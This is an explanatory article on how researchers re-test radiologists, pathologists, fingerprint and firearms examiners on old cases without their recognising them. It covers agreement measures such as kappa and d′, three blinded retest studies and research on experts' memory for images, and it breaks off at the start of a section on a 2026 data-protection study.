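# How to re-test human judges on old cases without their recognising them

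## What a blinded repeat measures

Many decisions rest on a trained person looking at something and giving a verdict: a radiologist on a chest X-ray, a pathologist on a slide of tissue, a fingerprint examiner on a pair of prints. Researchers who want to know how steady such verdicts are have a simple test. They take a case the person has already judged, show it again later, and compare the two answers. The comparison means little if the person remembers the case, so researchers try to keep the repetition from being noticed. A case that comes back to a judge who has not been told that it is a repeat is a blinded repeat. ("Case" here covers any single item up for judgement, and the "judge" is whoever gives the verdict, in whatever profession.)

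Suppose a radiologist looks at a chest X-ray in January, sees a faint shadow near the top of the left lung and reports signs of tuberculosis. In April she is given the same film under a new number, among films she has never seen, and reports a clear chest. The film is the same and she has had no news of the patient, so the difference between the two reports came from her.

A changed verdict on one film could be a slip. If a reader judges a hundred films twice, the share on which her two verdicts match is her repeatability, which medical papers often call intra-observer agreement. If a colleague reads the same hundred films, the share on which the two of them match is reproducibility, or inter-observer agreement. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) use the words this way in their retest of fingerprint examiners, *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*.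 But Vach and Gerke (2021), in *How Replicates Can Inform Potential Users of a Measurement Procedure*, complain that terms like reproducibility, reliability and agreement have no settled use.

Accuracy is how often a judge's verdicts match the truth, and a judge can be perfectly repeatable without being accurate. Suppose 20 of the 100 films come from patients whose tuberculosis a laboratory later confirms, and the radiologist never notices a shadow behind the collarbone. In 8 of the 20, the only shadow is there. She calls the other 12 positive and clears the remaining 88 in both January and April. Her repeatability is 100% and her accuracy is 92%, but she missed 40% of the patients with tuberculosis both times.

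Adding judges doesn't necessarily reveal errors, because an error that every reading shares doesn't show up in the agreement figures. Vach and Gerke give the example of PET/CT, a scan that doctors use to measure the active part of a tumour. Inflammation around the tumour looks just like the tumour, so each observer marks too large a region.

Disagreement is a bit more informative. If a film has a right answer and a judge gives it two opposite verdicts, one of them is wrong, though the repeat alone can't show which. But not every question has a right answer. Two fingerprints either come from the same finger or don't, but Ulery and colleagues point out that no absolute criterion exists for whether a smudged print holds enough information to justify a conclusion, so for that question they rely on what other examiners decide. *Diagnostic error in veterinary imaging*, a 2026 review, makes the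 same distinction in radiology between a discrepancy, which is a disagreement between two readings, and an error, which can be established only against a suitable reference standard.

### The X-ray studies of the 1940s

The re-reading study became prominent through a comparison of X-ray films. By the mid-1940s mass screening for tuberculosis was producing millions of chest films, and the US Veterans Administration wanted to know which type of X-ray worked best, as Lysen recounts in *Errors and fallibility in radiology* (2023). Carl Birkelo, the statistician Jacob Yerushalmy and their colleagues X-rayed some 1,200 people at one Veterans Administration institution on two small formats, on large paper negatives and on the large celluloid film that hospitals normally used. Five experts read all four sets. Two to three months after the experts finished, the team sent them the celluloid films again.

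The results appeared in the Journal of the American Medical Association in 1947, and none of the four types came out ahead. Yerushalmy explained why the second reading mattered in an article that followed Public Health Reports' editorial *Evaluating Roentgenographic Techniques* (1947). In his example, a man he calls reader N identified 59 people as positive on the celluloid films. Of those 59, N missed 27% on the smallest film, 30% on the other small format and 24% on paper. Most of these misses on the cheaper films came from N's own inconsistency, since his first reading of the celluloid films had also missed 22% of the people he called positive on his second reading of the same films.

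The readers differed from one another too. Out of 1,256 celluloid films, one reader called 56 positive and another called 100.

By later standards this was hardly a blinded repeat. Yerushalmy calls the second reading independent, but his article mentions no safeguard against memory apart from the interval, and readers who received the whole set again presumably knew it was the same one. Any effect of memory most likely made them look more consistent than they were.

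The radiologist Henry Garland followed up two years later with *On the scientific evaluation of diagnostic procedures* (1949). According to Lysen's summary of both reports, readers disagreed with each other in about 30% of cases and with their own earlier verdicts in about 20%. Danish and Dutch researchers ran replications at once, and radiologists often refused to believe the figures until they had re-read a set of films themselves.

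Those percentages are easy to misread without knowing what they are percentages of. Two readers who call 56 and 100 films positive can differ on at most 156 films, which is 12% of 1,256. So for the 1947 films, at least, 30% cannot be a share of the whole set, and is presumably a share of the films that somebody called positive, which is how Yerushalmy counted for reader N. If N changed his mind about equally often in both directions, he switched on roughly 26 films in all, so he disagreed with himself on about 2% of the whole set, compared with 22% by Yerushalmy's count.

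### Putting a number on agreement

Suppose, then, that a radiologist reads 100 films in January and again in April, with these (invented) results.

| | April: tuberculosis | April: clear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **January: tuberculosis** | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| **January: clear** | 6 | 74 | 80 |
| **Total** | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Percentage agreement is the number of films with matching verdicts divided by the number of films:

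A = (14 + 74) / 100 = 0.88, or 88%.

Some of that would happen anyway. A radiologist who called 20 films positive in January and another 20 in April, picking them blindfold each time, would still match herself on most of the films, because most of her verdicts would be "clear" on both occasions. Kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. The agreement to expect by chance, C, is the probability that both verdicts are positive plus the probability that both are clear, if the two readings have nothing to do with each other:

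C = (0.20 × 0.20) + (0.80 × 0.80) = 0.68.

Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible beyond chance:

kappa = (A − C) / (1 − C) = (0.88 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.625.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would give.

Kappa depends heavily on the mix of films. If she still had 12 disagreements, split evenly as in the table, but called 50 films positive each time, kappa would rise to 0.76. If she called only 7 positive each time, with a single film positive both times, it would drop to about 0.08. Percentage agreement is 88% in all three cases.

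Real studies show the same thing. In *Reliability and validity of the World Health Organization reading standards*, a study of children's chest films from Kilifi in Kenya, the main readers also graded the quality of each image. They agreed on 96% of the films, but kappa was only 0.15 because nearly every film was adequate, so they would have agreed on most of them by chance. In *Standardized Interpretation of Chest Radiographs in Cases of Pediatric Pneumonia*, eleven readers voluntarily reassessed a set of reference films eight months into the project. On average they matched their own earlier verdicts on 91% of films, which is lower than the agreement in Kilifi, but the mean kappa was much higher, at 0.82.

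Ulery and colleagues prefer plain percentage agreement to kappa because percentage agreement only describes what happened, whereas any correction for chance needs an assumption about how judges would behave if they were guessing. They also warn that both measures count all disagreements as equally serious. For example, one radiologist in *COVID-19 pneumonia chest radiographic severity score* graded 1,208 chest films twice and gave the same severity class 69% of the time, but the two grades differed by more than one class on only 8 films.

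It makes sense to publish the whole table. It also includes the result a patient might care about most, which neither summary gives. Of the 20 films this radiologist called positive in January, she cleared 6 (30%) in April.

The difficulty of the films matters as much as the number that are positive. Yerushalmy estimated that of 62 people with X-ray signs of tuberculosis, about 21 had lesions so plain that nobody missed them on any type of film. For the other 41, the average chance of a miss on any one reading was about 28%. If a study repeated only the 21 plain cases, it would record no misses by any judge.

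### Why the second reading has to be independent

These calculations depend on the radiologist reaching her April verdict by looking at the film in April. If she remembers her January verdict and repeats it, the table records one judgement twice.

Vach and Gerke consider repeated measurements good replicates if their errors are uncorrelated once the true value is fixed, so that the direction of one error gives no clue to the direction of the next. If judges remember a case, their errors tend to go the same way, so the two readings are closer together than they should be and the study underestimates the error. Vach and Gerke add that a repeatability figure depends on how the researchers produced the repeats, including how well the blinding worked and how much time passed. A figure of 88% from repeats a day apart is therefore not equivalent to 88% from repeats six months apart.

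The drawback of waiting longer is that over six months a judge may change permanently, through training, a new guideline, or just a shift in where she draws the line. This is called drift, and after a long gap the comparison includes it along with ordinary inconsistency.

"Remembering the case" can mean several things, and a study can rule out one while missing another. The relevant kind of memory is episodic memory, the memory of particular encounters. Haygood and Evans (2018), in *Memory Effects and Experimental Design*, illustrate it with an office chair. General knowledge is enough to recognise the object as a chair, but it takes episodic memory to tell whether it is the same chair you saw a few hours ago.

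Recognition is the sense of having seen a case before, and it may be only a feeling of familiarity. Verdict recall is remembering the answer one gave. A judge can recognise a case without recalling the verdict, just as people can recognise a face in an old class photograph without remembering the name. Haygood, a radiologist, describes having both at once. She was looking for nodules on chest films in a colleague's experiment, had found two on one film and was about to move on when she realised that she had seen it before and that it had three. She kept looking until she found the third.

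In her case, memory pulled the second reading towards the first. Haygood and Evans note that it could also push the two readings apart, if a judge who recognises a film tries so hard not to be swayed that she rejects a verdict she would otherwise have given. She may also "remember" a verdict she never gave on that film.

Implicit memory is harder to deal with. The January reading affects the April one even though the judge has no sense of having seen the film. She might find the shadow faster, or find the film easier to read. Psychologists have shown effects of this kind with other material, but Haygood and Evans wrote in 2018 that nobody had measured how much they matter in reading medical images. Asking judges whether they have seen a case before detects recognition, and asking what they said last time detects verdict recall. No question of this sort can detect implicit memory, because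 the judge has nothing to report.

### What the designer can set

The designer of a retest can limit the effect of memory in several ways. The first is the choice of cases to repeat. Haygood and Evans advise using as many films as the judges have time for and leaving out any with a striking oddity, because experts tend to remember these. The designer also sets the washout period, the time between readings in which memory can fade. She can change names, file numbers, incidental details and the order of the cases, and mix the repeats with new cases so that a familiar film doesn't stand out. She also decides what to tell the judges. Ulery and colleagues did not let their examiners know that they had seen the prints before. Afterwards she can use a recognition probe, asking the judges whether they have seen each case before, for repeats and new cases alike. If a judge says yes to half of the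 new cases, her yes to a repeat is little evidence that she recognised it. Studies that compare two conditions, such as film and a computer screen, can also use counterbalancing, in which half the judges start with film and half with the screen so that memory favours neither. Haygood and Evans rate this as the most helpful measure, and say a study that uses it can do without a time gap. Counterbalancing can't help a study of repeatability, which has only one condition and counts any verdict repeated from memory as agreement.

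## Three blinded retests, step by step

Researchers have run blinded retests on fingerprints, fired bullets and breast biopsies, and have published enough detail to follow each study from the first reading to the result. The teams differed in what they told the judges and how they disguised the repeats. In all three studies, judges mostly repeated their verdicts at the ends of the scale but often changed those in the middle.

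### Fingerprints, seven months apart

A fingerprint examiner compares a latent, a print somebody left by accident, with an exemplar, a cleaner print from a known person. In the test that Ulery and colleagues used, the examiner first saw only the latent and judged whether it had enough detail to identify a person, enough only to rule a person out, or not enough for either. Unless she chose the last option, the software then showed her the exemplar, and she chose individualization (both prints come from the same finger), exclusion (they don't) or inconclusive. She took the pairs in a fixed order and couldn't go back to change an answer.

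In the first test, 169 examiners each judged about 100 pairs of fingerprints. The researchers knew which pairs matched because they had collected the prints under controlled conditions. To get nonmatching pairs that looked alike, they picked difficult comparisons from searches of the FBI's database of about 580 million fingers.

About seven months later, 72 of the examiners each took a retest of 25 pairs they had already judged. The team didn't tell the examiners that the pairs were repeats, or how it had chosen them. It also hadn't given them their results from the first test, so no examiner could have changed an answer because they had learned it was wrong.

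The team chose each examiner's 25 pairs partly by her earlier errors. Nine were nonmatching pairs, drawn at random except that if she had wrongly declared a match, she got that pair again. Of the 16 matching pairs, 11 came at random from those she had not wrongly excluded the first time, and up to five were pairs she had wrongly excluded. If she had wrongly excluded fewer than five, the team filled the remaining places with more random pairs, which it left out of the analysis.

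The team over-sampled errors to have enough to study. In the first test, examiners wrongly excluded 6.3% of matching pairs, so a random draw of 16 such pairs each would have contained about one error per examiner, or some 70 in all. Over-sampling produced 226. The results follow, by first verdict.

| First verdict | Pairs retested | Same verdict again |
|---|---|---|
| Correct individualization | 265 | 89.1% |
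| Correct exclusion | 470 | 90.6% |
| No conclusion, matching pair | 527 | 90.9% |
| No conclusion, nonmatching pair | 175 | 73.1% |
| Wrong exclusion | 226 | 30.1% |
| Wrong individualization | 4 | 0% |

(For exclusions the article's abstract gives 90.1%, but the counts in its table, 426 out of 470, come to 90.6%. The fourth wrong individualization comes from a smaller retest of other examiners after three months.)

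Most of the changes were to or from "inconclusive", but some were outright reversals. Of the 265 correct individualizations, examiners changed 20 to no conclusion and 9 to a wrong exclusion. Of the 226 wrong exclusions, they repeated 68, changed 97 to inconclusive, correctly individualized 47 and decided that the latent had no value in the remaining 14. Ulery and colleagues treat this as a test of self-checking. An examiner who looks again months later catches about 70% of her own wrong exclusions. Ulery and colleagues estimate that a different examiner, working independently, would catch 81%. Part of the reason is that some examiners make many more of these errors than others, so a colleague picked at random is likely to be less error-prone than the person who made the mistake.

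It's easy to misread the agreement on matching pairs. Ulery and colleagues put it at about 90%, but they calculated it from the random draw, which by design contained no pair that the examiner had wrongly excluded, and the wrong exclusions are the least stable verdicts of all. If you put them back in at the rate at which they occurred in the first test, agreement drops to about 86%:

0.937 × 90.3% + 0.063 × 30.1% = 86.5%.

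Pooling all the retested pairs would err in the other direction and give 77%, because the retest contained far more old errors than a normal run of cases would. Anyone who selects repeat cases by the first verdict has to correct for that selection afterwards, so the team declined to publish a single overall percentage.

The first test also had a shorter retest inside it. The same latent could belong to more than one pair, and on 900 occasions an examiner met a latent that she had already judged hours or days before (the median was seven days). Examiners changed their verdict on whether the latent was good enough to identify somebody 7.8% of the time, compared with 10.3% after seven months. So about three quarters of the inconsistency was there within about a week, despite anything the examiners remembered. The extra 2.5 points might reflect memory that made the early verdicts more consistent,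 or drift that made the later ones less so, and these data can't separate the two.

The changes also clustered on prints that had divided the examiners in the first test. Of the 389 matching pairs in the retest, examiners had been unanimous on 257 about whether to individualize. On retest, at least one examiner changed that decision on only 2 of those 257 pairs, but on 44 of the other 132. Examiners were also less consistent on difficult prints. They repeated 92% of the individualizations they had rated medium or easier and 69% of those they had rated difficult.

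Every pair in the retest was a repeat, so an examiner who recognised two or three could have guessed that the rest were repeats too. The team doesn't report checking whether examiners recognised any pairs, so we don't know if this happened. The 72 were also not quite typical of the original group. In the first test, they had wrongly excluded 8.8% of the matching pairs they compared, against 6.4% for the examiners who didn't return. They all knew they were taking a test, which may have made them more careful than usual, or bolder. Other researchers have avoided this problem by slipping examiners' own old cases back into their ordinary work.

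### Bullets by post

Bullets are harder to present afresh than fingerprint images, which are files on a screen, because bullets must be transported and the judge handles and sometimes marks them. The FBI and Ames Laboratory, a US Department of Energy laboratory at Iowa State University, faced this problem in a study of firearms examiners, the people who testify whether a particular gun fired a particular bullet. *Planning, design and logistics of a decision analysis study* (Monson, Smith and Bajic, 2022) describes how the teams handled it.

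Each comparison set held three bullets or three cartridge cases, two from one gun and a third that might or might not have come from it. A packet contained 15 sets of bullets and 15 of cartridge cases, and an examiner who stayed to the end received six packets over two years. About a third of the sets were true matches, but the number varied from 3 to 7 in every 15 so that examiners could not work out the answers by counting. The FBI chose guns that were hard to tell apart, including pistols whose barrels the manufacturer had cut one after another with the same tool.

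The laboratory re-tested examiners by sending out whole packets again. A returned packet could go back to the same examiner, to measure repeatability, or to a different one, to measure reproducibility. The instructions asked examiners who identified a bullet to mark the groove, or the raised strip between grooves, that had convinced them. Before sending a packet out again, the staff removed these marks, cleaned the specimens and gave the packet and its sets new random numbers. Each bullet or cartridge case also carried a square barcode, which a person can't read by eye. *Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons* (Chumbley, Morris and colleagues, 2021) reports that the barcodes made it difficult for participants to spot specimens they had seen before. The barcodes did not change between mailings, so a determined examiner could have recognised repeats by scanning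 them all and keeping a list.

Ames also split its staff. One group knew the examiners' names and addresses and handled the post, and another knew which sets matched. The groups exchanged sealed packets under a separate code, so nobody who talked to an examiner could let slip an answer.

According to Dorfman and Valliant (2022), in *A Re-analysis of Repeatability and Reproducibility in the Ames-USDOE-FBI Study*, the letter inviting examiners to take part listed repeatability among the things the study would measure. An examiner could have inferred from this that some packets would come back, though not which ones. The blinding was therefore weaker than in the fingerprint retest, where the examiners had no such warning. Monson and colleagues call the study double-blind but acknowledge that the participants had to know they were in a study, because the law requires informed consent.

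The designers required at least one other packet between the two issues of the same packet, but set no minimum number of months. If the six mailings were evenly spread over the two years, the gap was at least eight months, but examiners worked at their own speed. Each examiner judged at least 30 other sets in between. On the reporting form, examiners recorded the verdict, the difficulty and the time spent on each set, but not whether it looked familiar. Shorter times on repeated sets could in principle hint that examiners remembered them.

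Examiners could give six answers: identification, elimination (a different gun), unsuitable for comparison, and three grades of inconclusive. Inconclusive A leans towards identification, B is neutral and C leans towards elimination. The figures below are the shares of repeated bullet sets on which an examiner gave the same answer both times.

| How the answers are counted | Matching bullets | Nonmatching bullets |
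|---|---|---|
| All six answers separate | 79.0% | 64.7% |
| Three inconclusive grades merged | 83.4% | 83.6% |
| A merged with identification, C with elimination | 85.5% | 71.3% |

Examiners changed their answer on nonmatching bullets more than a third of the time, but over half of those changes (349 out of 654) were from one grade of inconclusive to another. They rarely switched between identification and elimination, doing so on 16 of 960 matching sets and 7 of 1,855 nonmatching ones.

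Here too, examiners did not repeat most of their errors. They wrongly identified 19 nonmatching sets in the first reading and repeated the mistake on 2 of them in the second. They wrongly eliminated 33 matching sets and repeated 13 of those errors, or 39%, not far from the 30% for fingerprints.

In the same study, Chumbley and colleagues estimate that examiners wrongly identified only about 0.7% of nonmatching bullets in the first round. Examiners can have a low error rate and still change their answers on a retest because the study never counts "inconclusive" as an error. An examiner can call the same nonmatching bullets inconclusive in spring and eliminate them in winter without making an error by the study's count.

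The main weakness of the design is that so many examiners dropped out. The study began with 256 volunteers, many of whom left when the first packet arrived and they saw how much work it was. Of these, 173 returned at least some results, 105 supplied the data on repeatability and 79 finished all six packets. Nobody can say which way this shifted the figures, but the effect could be large. In the first round, 13 of the 173 examiners made 54 of the 112 outright errors, so the group's measured consistency would depend on whether those 13 stayed.

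### Is better than chance good enough?

The Ames team reported these results to the FBI in 2020 and concluded that examiners "score high in repeatability". Dorfman and Valliant looked at the same tables and called the repeatability mediocre at best. The disagreement has practical consequences because lawyers have continued to submit the report as evidence in American courts, even though it was withdrawn from public release in 2021.

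For each examiner, the report compares observed agreement, which is plain percentage agreement, with expected agreement, which is the chance agreement used in kappa. For matching bullets, observed agreement averaged 77.7% and expected agreement 63.7%. For nonmatching bullets, the averages were 63.4% and 55.8%. (These differ slightly from the figures in the table because they are averages over examiners.) Nearly all the examiners had higher observed than expected agreement, and a statistical test ruled out luck as the explanation. From this, the team concluded that the examiners were repeatable.

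Dorfman and Valliant object that this compares examiners with someone who has no skill. They imagine a light that flashes blue 10% of the time, red 50% and green 40%. If a man who can't see the colours but knows these proportions guesses his way through the same series twice, he will agree with himself on about 42% of flashes (0.1² + 0.5² + 0.4²). This is the expected agreement, so an examiner who exceeds it has shown only that she isn't just guessing. Even Cohen, when he introduced kappa, wrote that it is trivial to know that agreement is better than chance, because one usually expects far more.

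They propose a stricter standard for work that can send people to prison, requiring observed agreement of at least 90% or a kappa of at least 0.80. They didn't have the data to calculate each examiner's kappa, so they drew the line for 0.80 on the report's graphs, and only a few examiners were above it. As a rough estimate, the report's averages give a kappa of about 0.39 for matching bullets and 0.17 for nonmatching ones.

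They are right about the bar, but kappa is a poor replacement in this table. Kappa falls when nearly all the verdicts are the same, as with the image grades in the Kilifi study, and every nonmatching set has the same correct answer. Suppose a good examiner eliminates all ten nonmatching sets the first time, then eliminates nine the second time and calls the last one inconclusive. She agrees with herself on 90%, but the agreement expected by chance is also 90% (1.0 × 0.9), so her kappa is 0. She also fails the Ames test because she hasn't beaten chance, so neither measure distinguishes her from the man guessing at the lights.

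Some of the repeatability in this study comes from laboratory policy and examiners' habits. Some laboratories don't allow their examiners to eliminate a gun on the basis of microscopic marks and require "inconclusive" instead. An examiner from such a laboratory will give much the same answer to every nonmatching set, both times, whatever she sees. In an earlier Ames study, when examiners found too little corresponding detail, 44% of them called it an elimination, 21% called it inconclusive and 35% did sometimes one, sometimes the other. Individuals are much more predictable than the group, which is probably why expected agreement on nonmatching bullets averages 56% when the Ames team calculates it for each examiner separately, but only 28% when Dorfman and Valliant treat all the examiners as one person.

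The plain table of first answers against second answers better supports the critics. Even with the inconclusive grades merged, examiners gave a different answer the second time on about one set of bullets in six.

A year later, the FBI's researchers published *Repeatability and reproducibility of comparison decisions by firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2023). Averaging the results over bullets and cartridge cases, they get 78.3% for matching sets and 64.5% for nonmatching ones. They again argue that observed agreement exceeds expected agreement, and add that many of the disagreements were between a definite answer and an inconclusive one. They also call examiners' decisions trustworthy in the sense that examiners seldom identify nonmatching items or eliminate matching ones. This is a good defence of the examiners' accuracy, but it doesn't answer the objection that chance is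 the wrong standard for repeatability.

### Breast biopsies, nine months apart

The third study, *A Randomized Study Comparing Digital Imaging to Traditional Glass Slide Microscopy* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2017), tested whether pathologists read breast biopsies as accurately on a computer screen as under a microscope. The team gave each pathologist one of four sets of 60 biopsies, with one slide per biopsy, and randomly assigned them to glass slides or digital images. At least nine months later (the original plan was six), each pathologist read the same 60 biopsies again, in a format that was again chosen at random. Each pathologist saw the cases in a different random order, which changed between the two phases. The team did not tell the pathologists that they had seen the cases before.

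The researchers chose a harder set of cases than a pathologist would see in a normal week. By the consensus of three specialists, 30% were benign, 30% showed atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer), 30% were ductal carcinoma in situ, in which the cancer cells are still confined to the milk ducts, and 10% were invasive cancer. As in the fingerprint retest, there were no new cases among the repeats, so a pathologist who remembered one unusual slide had some reason to suspect that the other 59 were repeats too.

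The best protection against recognising a case was probably the other work participants did between readings. The pathologists most commonly reported seeing five to nine breast cases a week, or roughly 200 to 350 other biopsies over the nine months between the first reading and the second. A firearms examiner in the Ames study had at least 30 other sets from the study, plus any casework.

Of the 208 pathologists who completed the first phase, 172 completed the second, a much higher return rate than in the firearms study, which used six packets. Pathologists who used glass slides both times gave the same diagnosis on 79% of cases, compared with 77% for those who switched format and 73% for those who used the screen both times.

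Switching formats in effect disguised the slides, though the team didn't intend it to, because a slide looks different on a monitor and the pathologist moves around it with a mouse instead of a microscope stage. If visual memory had been inflating the 79% agreement, agreement should have fallen when the format changed. It fell by two points, which could be chance (P = 0.08). Agreement was lowest among pathologists who saw the same digital image twice, where memory should have helped as much as it did with glass. The simplest explanation is that borderline cases are harder to read on a screen and that memory played little part.

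Elmore and colleagues still worried about memory. They decided in advance to compare the accuracy of glass and digital using only the first phase, so that they wouldn't have to assume anything about what carried over into the second. But measuring repeatability requires the second reading, so for that they could rely only on the gap between readings, the reshuffled order and the fact that participants weren't told about the repeats.

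The group also separately analysed the 49 pathologists who read glass slides in both phases, which is the cleanest measure of one person reading the same biopsy twice. Each read 60 slides twice, for 2,940 pairs of readings. They agreed with their own earlier diagnosis 92% of the time for invasive cancer, 84% each for carcinoma in situ and benign tissue, and 53% for atypia.

Atypia is the middle of the scale, and middle verdicts were also the least stable in the other two studies. Fingerprint examiners who judged a latent good enough only to rule a person out said so again 55% of the time, compared with 93% for latents good enough to identify someone. Firearms examiners who chose Inconclusive A for a set of nonmatching bullets chose it again 33% of the time. One reason is that a middle verdict can move in two directions, while a verdict at the end of the scale can move in only one. This also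 means that a retest with fewer categories will make the same judges look more consistent.

### How much memory could have added

None of the three teams reports asking the judges whether the cases looked familiar, so there is no direct evidence that the disguises worked. But comparing how often judges agree with themselves and how often they agree with each other gives a rough limit on how much memory could have raised the results.

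Even if judges remember nothing of the cases, on average they will agree with themselves at least as often as with each other, because each brings the same habits to both readings. Suppose one pathologist would call a borderline slide atypia nine times out of ten, and another would do so five times out of ten. The first agrees with herself 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²) and the second 50% of the time, an average of 66%. They agree with each other 50% of the time (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5). The 16-point difference comes from their different habits.

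Memory for earlier verdicts would normally widen the gap between judges' agreement with themselves and their agreement with colleagues. That gap also includes the effect of habit, so memory can't have added more than the whole gap unless judges changed their standards between readings. Such a change would lower self-agreement and could hide some of the effect of memory.

| Decision | Same judge twice | Two judges | Gap (points) |
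|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsies: invasive cancer | 92% | 89% | 3 |
| Biopsies: carcinoma in situ | 84% | 79% | 5 |
| Biopsies: atypia | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| Biopsies: benign | 84% | 77% | 7 |
| Latents that examiners disputed: good enough to identify someone? | 83.3% | 75.2% | 8.1 |
| Matching bullets, inconclusives merged | 83.4% | 72.4% | 11.0 |
| Nonmatching bullets, inconclusives merged | 83.6% | 54.6% | 29.0 |

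For biopsies, if there was no drift, memory can't have added more than about 10 points, even for atypia. The true figure is probably much smaller, since pathologists surely do differ in where they draw the line. The limit is similar for latents, where the row covers the 197 prints on which the examiners had not been unanimous.

We can infer almost nothing about memory from the 29-point gap for nonmatching bullets, because most of it could be due either to differences in laboratory policy or to examiners recognising a packet and remembering their earlier answer. Telling these explanations apart would require a recognition probe or a comparison of how long examiners spent on a set the first and second time.

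## How well experts recognise cases they have seen

Other researchers have directly measured how well experts, mostly radiologists, recognise old cases. They usually run an old/new recognition test, in which people see a set of images and later a second set that mixes repeats with new ones. People label each image in the second set "old" or "new". Calling a repeat "old" is a hit, and calling a new image "old" is a false alarm.

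Researchers combine the hit rate with the false-alarm rate, because someone who says "old" every time has a hit rate of 100% without recognising any cases. If a radiologist says "old" to 14 out of 20 repeated films and to 6 out of 20 new ones, her hit rate, H, is 0.70 and her false-alarm rate, F, is 0.30.

One correction assumes that she truly recognises some share of the repeats, R, and guesses on the others, saying "old" as often as she does to new films. Then

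H = R + (1 − R) × F,

and solving for R gives the guess-corrected rate:

R = (H − F) / (1 − F) = (0.70 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.57, or 57%.

The sensitivity index, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), treats recognition as a matter of degree. Every film feels familiar to some extent. Repeats feel more familiar on average, but the two groups overlap, and the judge says "old" to any film above a threshold of her own. If familiarity follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, d′ is the distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations:

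d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For this radiologist, d′ is 0.524 − (−0.524), or about 1.05. A d′ of 0 means that she can't tell old from new. At a d′ of 2, someone who makes both kinds of mistake equally often is right 84% of the time.

### Radiographs, mountains and forests

Evans, Marom and colleagues (2016), in *Radiologists remember mountains better than radiographs, or do they?*, tested the recognition memory of 12 radiologists, who read an average of 140 chest films a week, and 12 people with no medical training. Each person was told to memorise 72 chest films, saw each one for three seconds, and then immediately took a test containing 36 of those films and 36 new ones. Both groups also did this with photographs of everyday scenes such as beaches, mountains and cities.

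Radiologists and an untrained group remembered the scenes about equally well, with d′ scores of 2.06 and 1.77 respectively. The radiologists remembered chest films better than the untrained group did, but their d′ was only 0.80, against 0.24.

Evans had found the same pattern in an earlier experiment with 13 radiologists who specialised in mammograms (breast X-rays) and 10 cytologists, who look for cancer cells under a microscope. Both groups scored a d′ of about 1 on images from their own field and above 2 on scenes and everyday objects, which they remembered no better than untrained people did. So expertise improves experts' memory for images from their own field, but not enough to make it good.

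The likely reason is that medical images look so alike. Every chest film shows two lungs, a heart and 12 pairs of ribs in shades of grey, and a feature that all the films share can't help anybody tell them apart. To check this, Evans and colleagues ran the test again with 11 radiologists and changed how varied the images were. The X-rays were now a mixture of body parts, from skulls to ankles, and the scenes were all forests. The team tested some images immediately and others after an average of 50 days. The table gives the radiologists' results from both experiments. (The guess-corrected rates follow from the average hits and false alarms.)

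| Images | Test | Hits | False alarms | d′ | Guess-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed everyday scenes | At once | 86% | 17% | 2.06 | 83% |
| Mixed bone and joint films | At once | 73% | 19% | 1.48 | 67% |
| Forests | At once | 70% | 35% | 0.90 | 54% |
| Chest films | At once | 69% | 38% | 0.80 | 50% |
| Forests | About 50 days | 63% | 57% | 0.16 | 14% |
| Mixed bone and joint films | About 50 days | 47% | 47% | 0.02 | 0% |

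When Evans and colleagues changed the variety of the images, radiologists remembered X-rays better than scenes. The researchers conclude that the variety of the set matters more to memory than the viewer's expertise. They also suggest that a radiologist's skill may not depend much on remembering particular films, since the job is to recognise the same disease in patients who look different.

After 50 days, recognition had dropped so far that the radiologists said "old" to 47% of the repeated films and 47% of the new ones, so the test detected no conscious memory of the films. But they had seen each film for only three seconds, less time than a radiologist spends on one in practice. Haygood and Evans point out that people are more likely to remember an image the longer they look at it, so a radiologist who spends a minute or two on a film and gives a verdict may remember it for longer.

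### Recognition in ordinary reading

Ryan, Haygood and colleagues (2011), in *The "memory effect" for repeated radiologic observations*, came closer to normal working conditions. They asked 24 experienced radiologists to check chest films for the position of a central line, a tube placed in a large vein near the heart. One to three days later, the radiologists looked at a second set, half of it repeats, and rated on a six-point scale how sure they were that they had seen each film before. Across all readers, 67% of these judgements were correct. That corresponds to a d′ of about 0.9, if they missed repeats as often as they mistook new films for repeats.

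The readers were rarely sure, though. Those at one of the two centres gave the top rating, "definitely included", to an average of 2.5 of the 20 repeats, and those at the other gave it to 4.9. Rating at random would put an average of 3.3 films in each of the six categories. Ryan and colleagues conclude that there is a memory effect, but mainly at low confidence.

People might remember cases better if they know a memory test is coming. Haygood, Liu and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Memory for Previously Viewed Radiographs and the Effect of Prior Knowledge*. Thirteen radiologists looked for nodules in two sets of 40 chest films, 20 of which were in both sets. Eight knew in advance that they would have to pick out the repeats and five didn't. The two groups did not differ significantly, and overall the readers correctly identified 60.7% of the films as repeated or new. With groups this small,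 only a large difference would have shown up. Still, the result makes it less likely that experiments in which people try to memorise the images greatly exaggerate what a judge remembers by accident.

In *Diagnostic accuracy of mammography readers and their memory performance have no correlation*, Kok, Pitman and colleagues (2010) tested radiologists on 100 mammograms, 23 of them with cancers, and found no link between how accurately they read the mammograms and how well they remembered them. This suggests that researchers can't predict from a judge's skill how likely she is to recognise a repeated case.

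The longest gap comes from a study of breast radiologists that Haygood and Evans recount. The researchers collected mammograms that these radiologists had themselves read in the clinic between one and three years earlier, mixed them with mammograms that colleagues had read, and asked the radiologists which ones were theirs. They did this twice, with four radiologists and 33 mammograms the first time and four other radiologists and 48 mammograms the second. (Later summaries tend to mention only one of the two rounds, so the numbers vary from one account to the next.)

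The four radiologists in the first round each saw seven of their own cases among the mammograms, five cancers they had found and two they had missed. The four in the second round each saw 12 of their own, because the researchers added five in which the radiologist had wrongly suspected cancer. Across both rounds, the radiologists had 76 chances to recognise a case. Seven of the eight recognised none, and the eighth recognised one, which he interpreted differently from the first time. Seeing only the mammograms probably made recognition harder, because in the clinic they had also had the patient's earlier films and reports.

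### Recognising a patient a day and a half later

Hospitals remove patients' names from films they share for research, but ethics committees and data protection officers sometimes fear that a radiologist will recognise a patient anyway. Fink, Römer and colleagues (2026), in *Radiologists' memory as a data protection risk*, wanted an upper limit on this risk, so they left only a short gap between the two readings and used repeat patients for half of the second.

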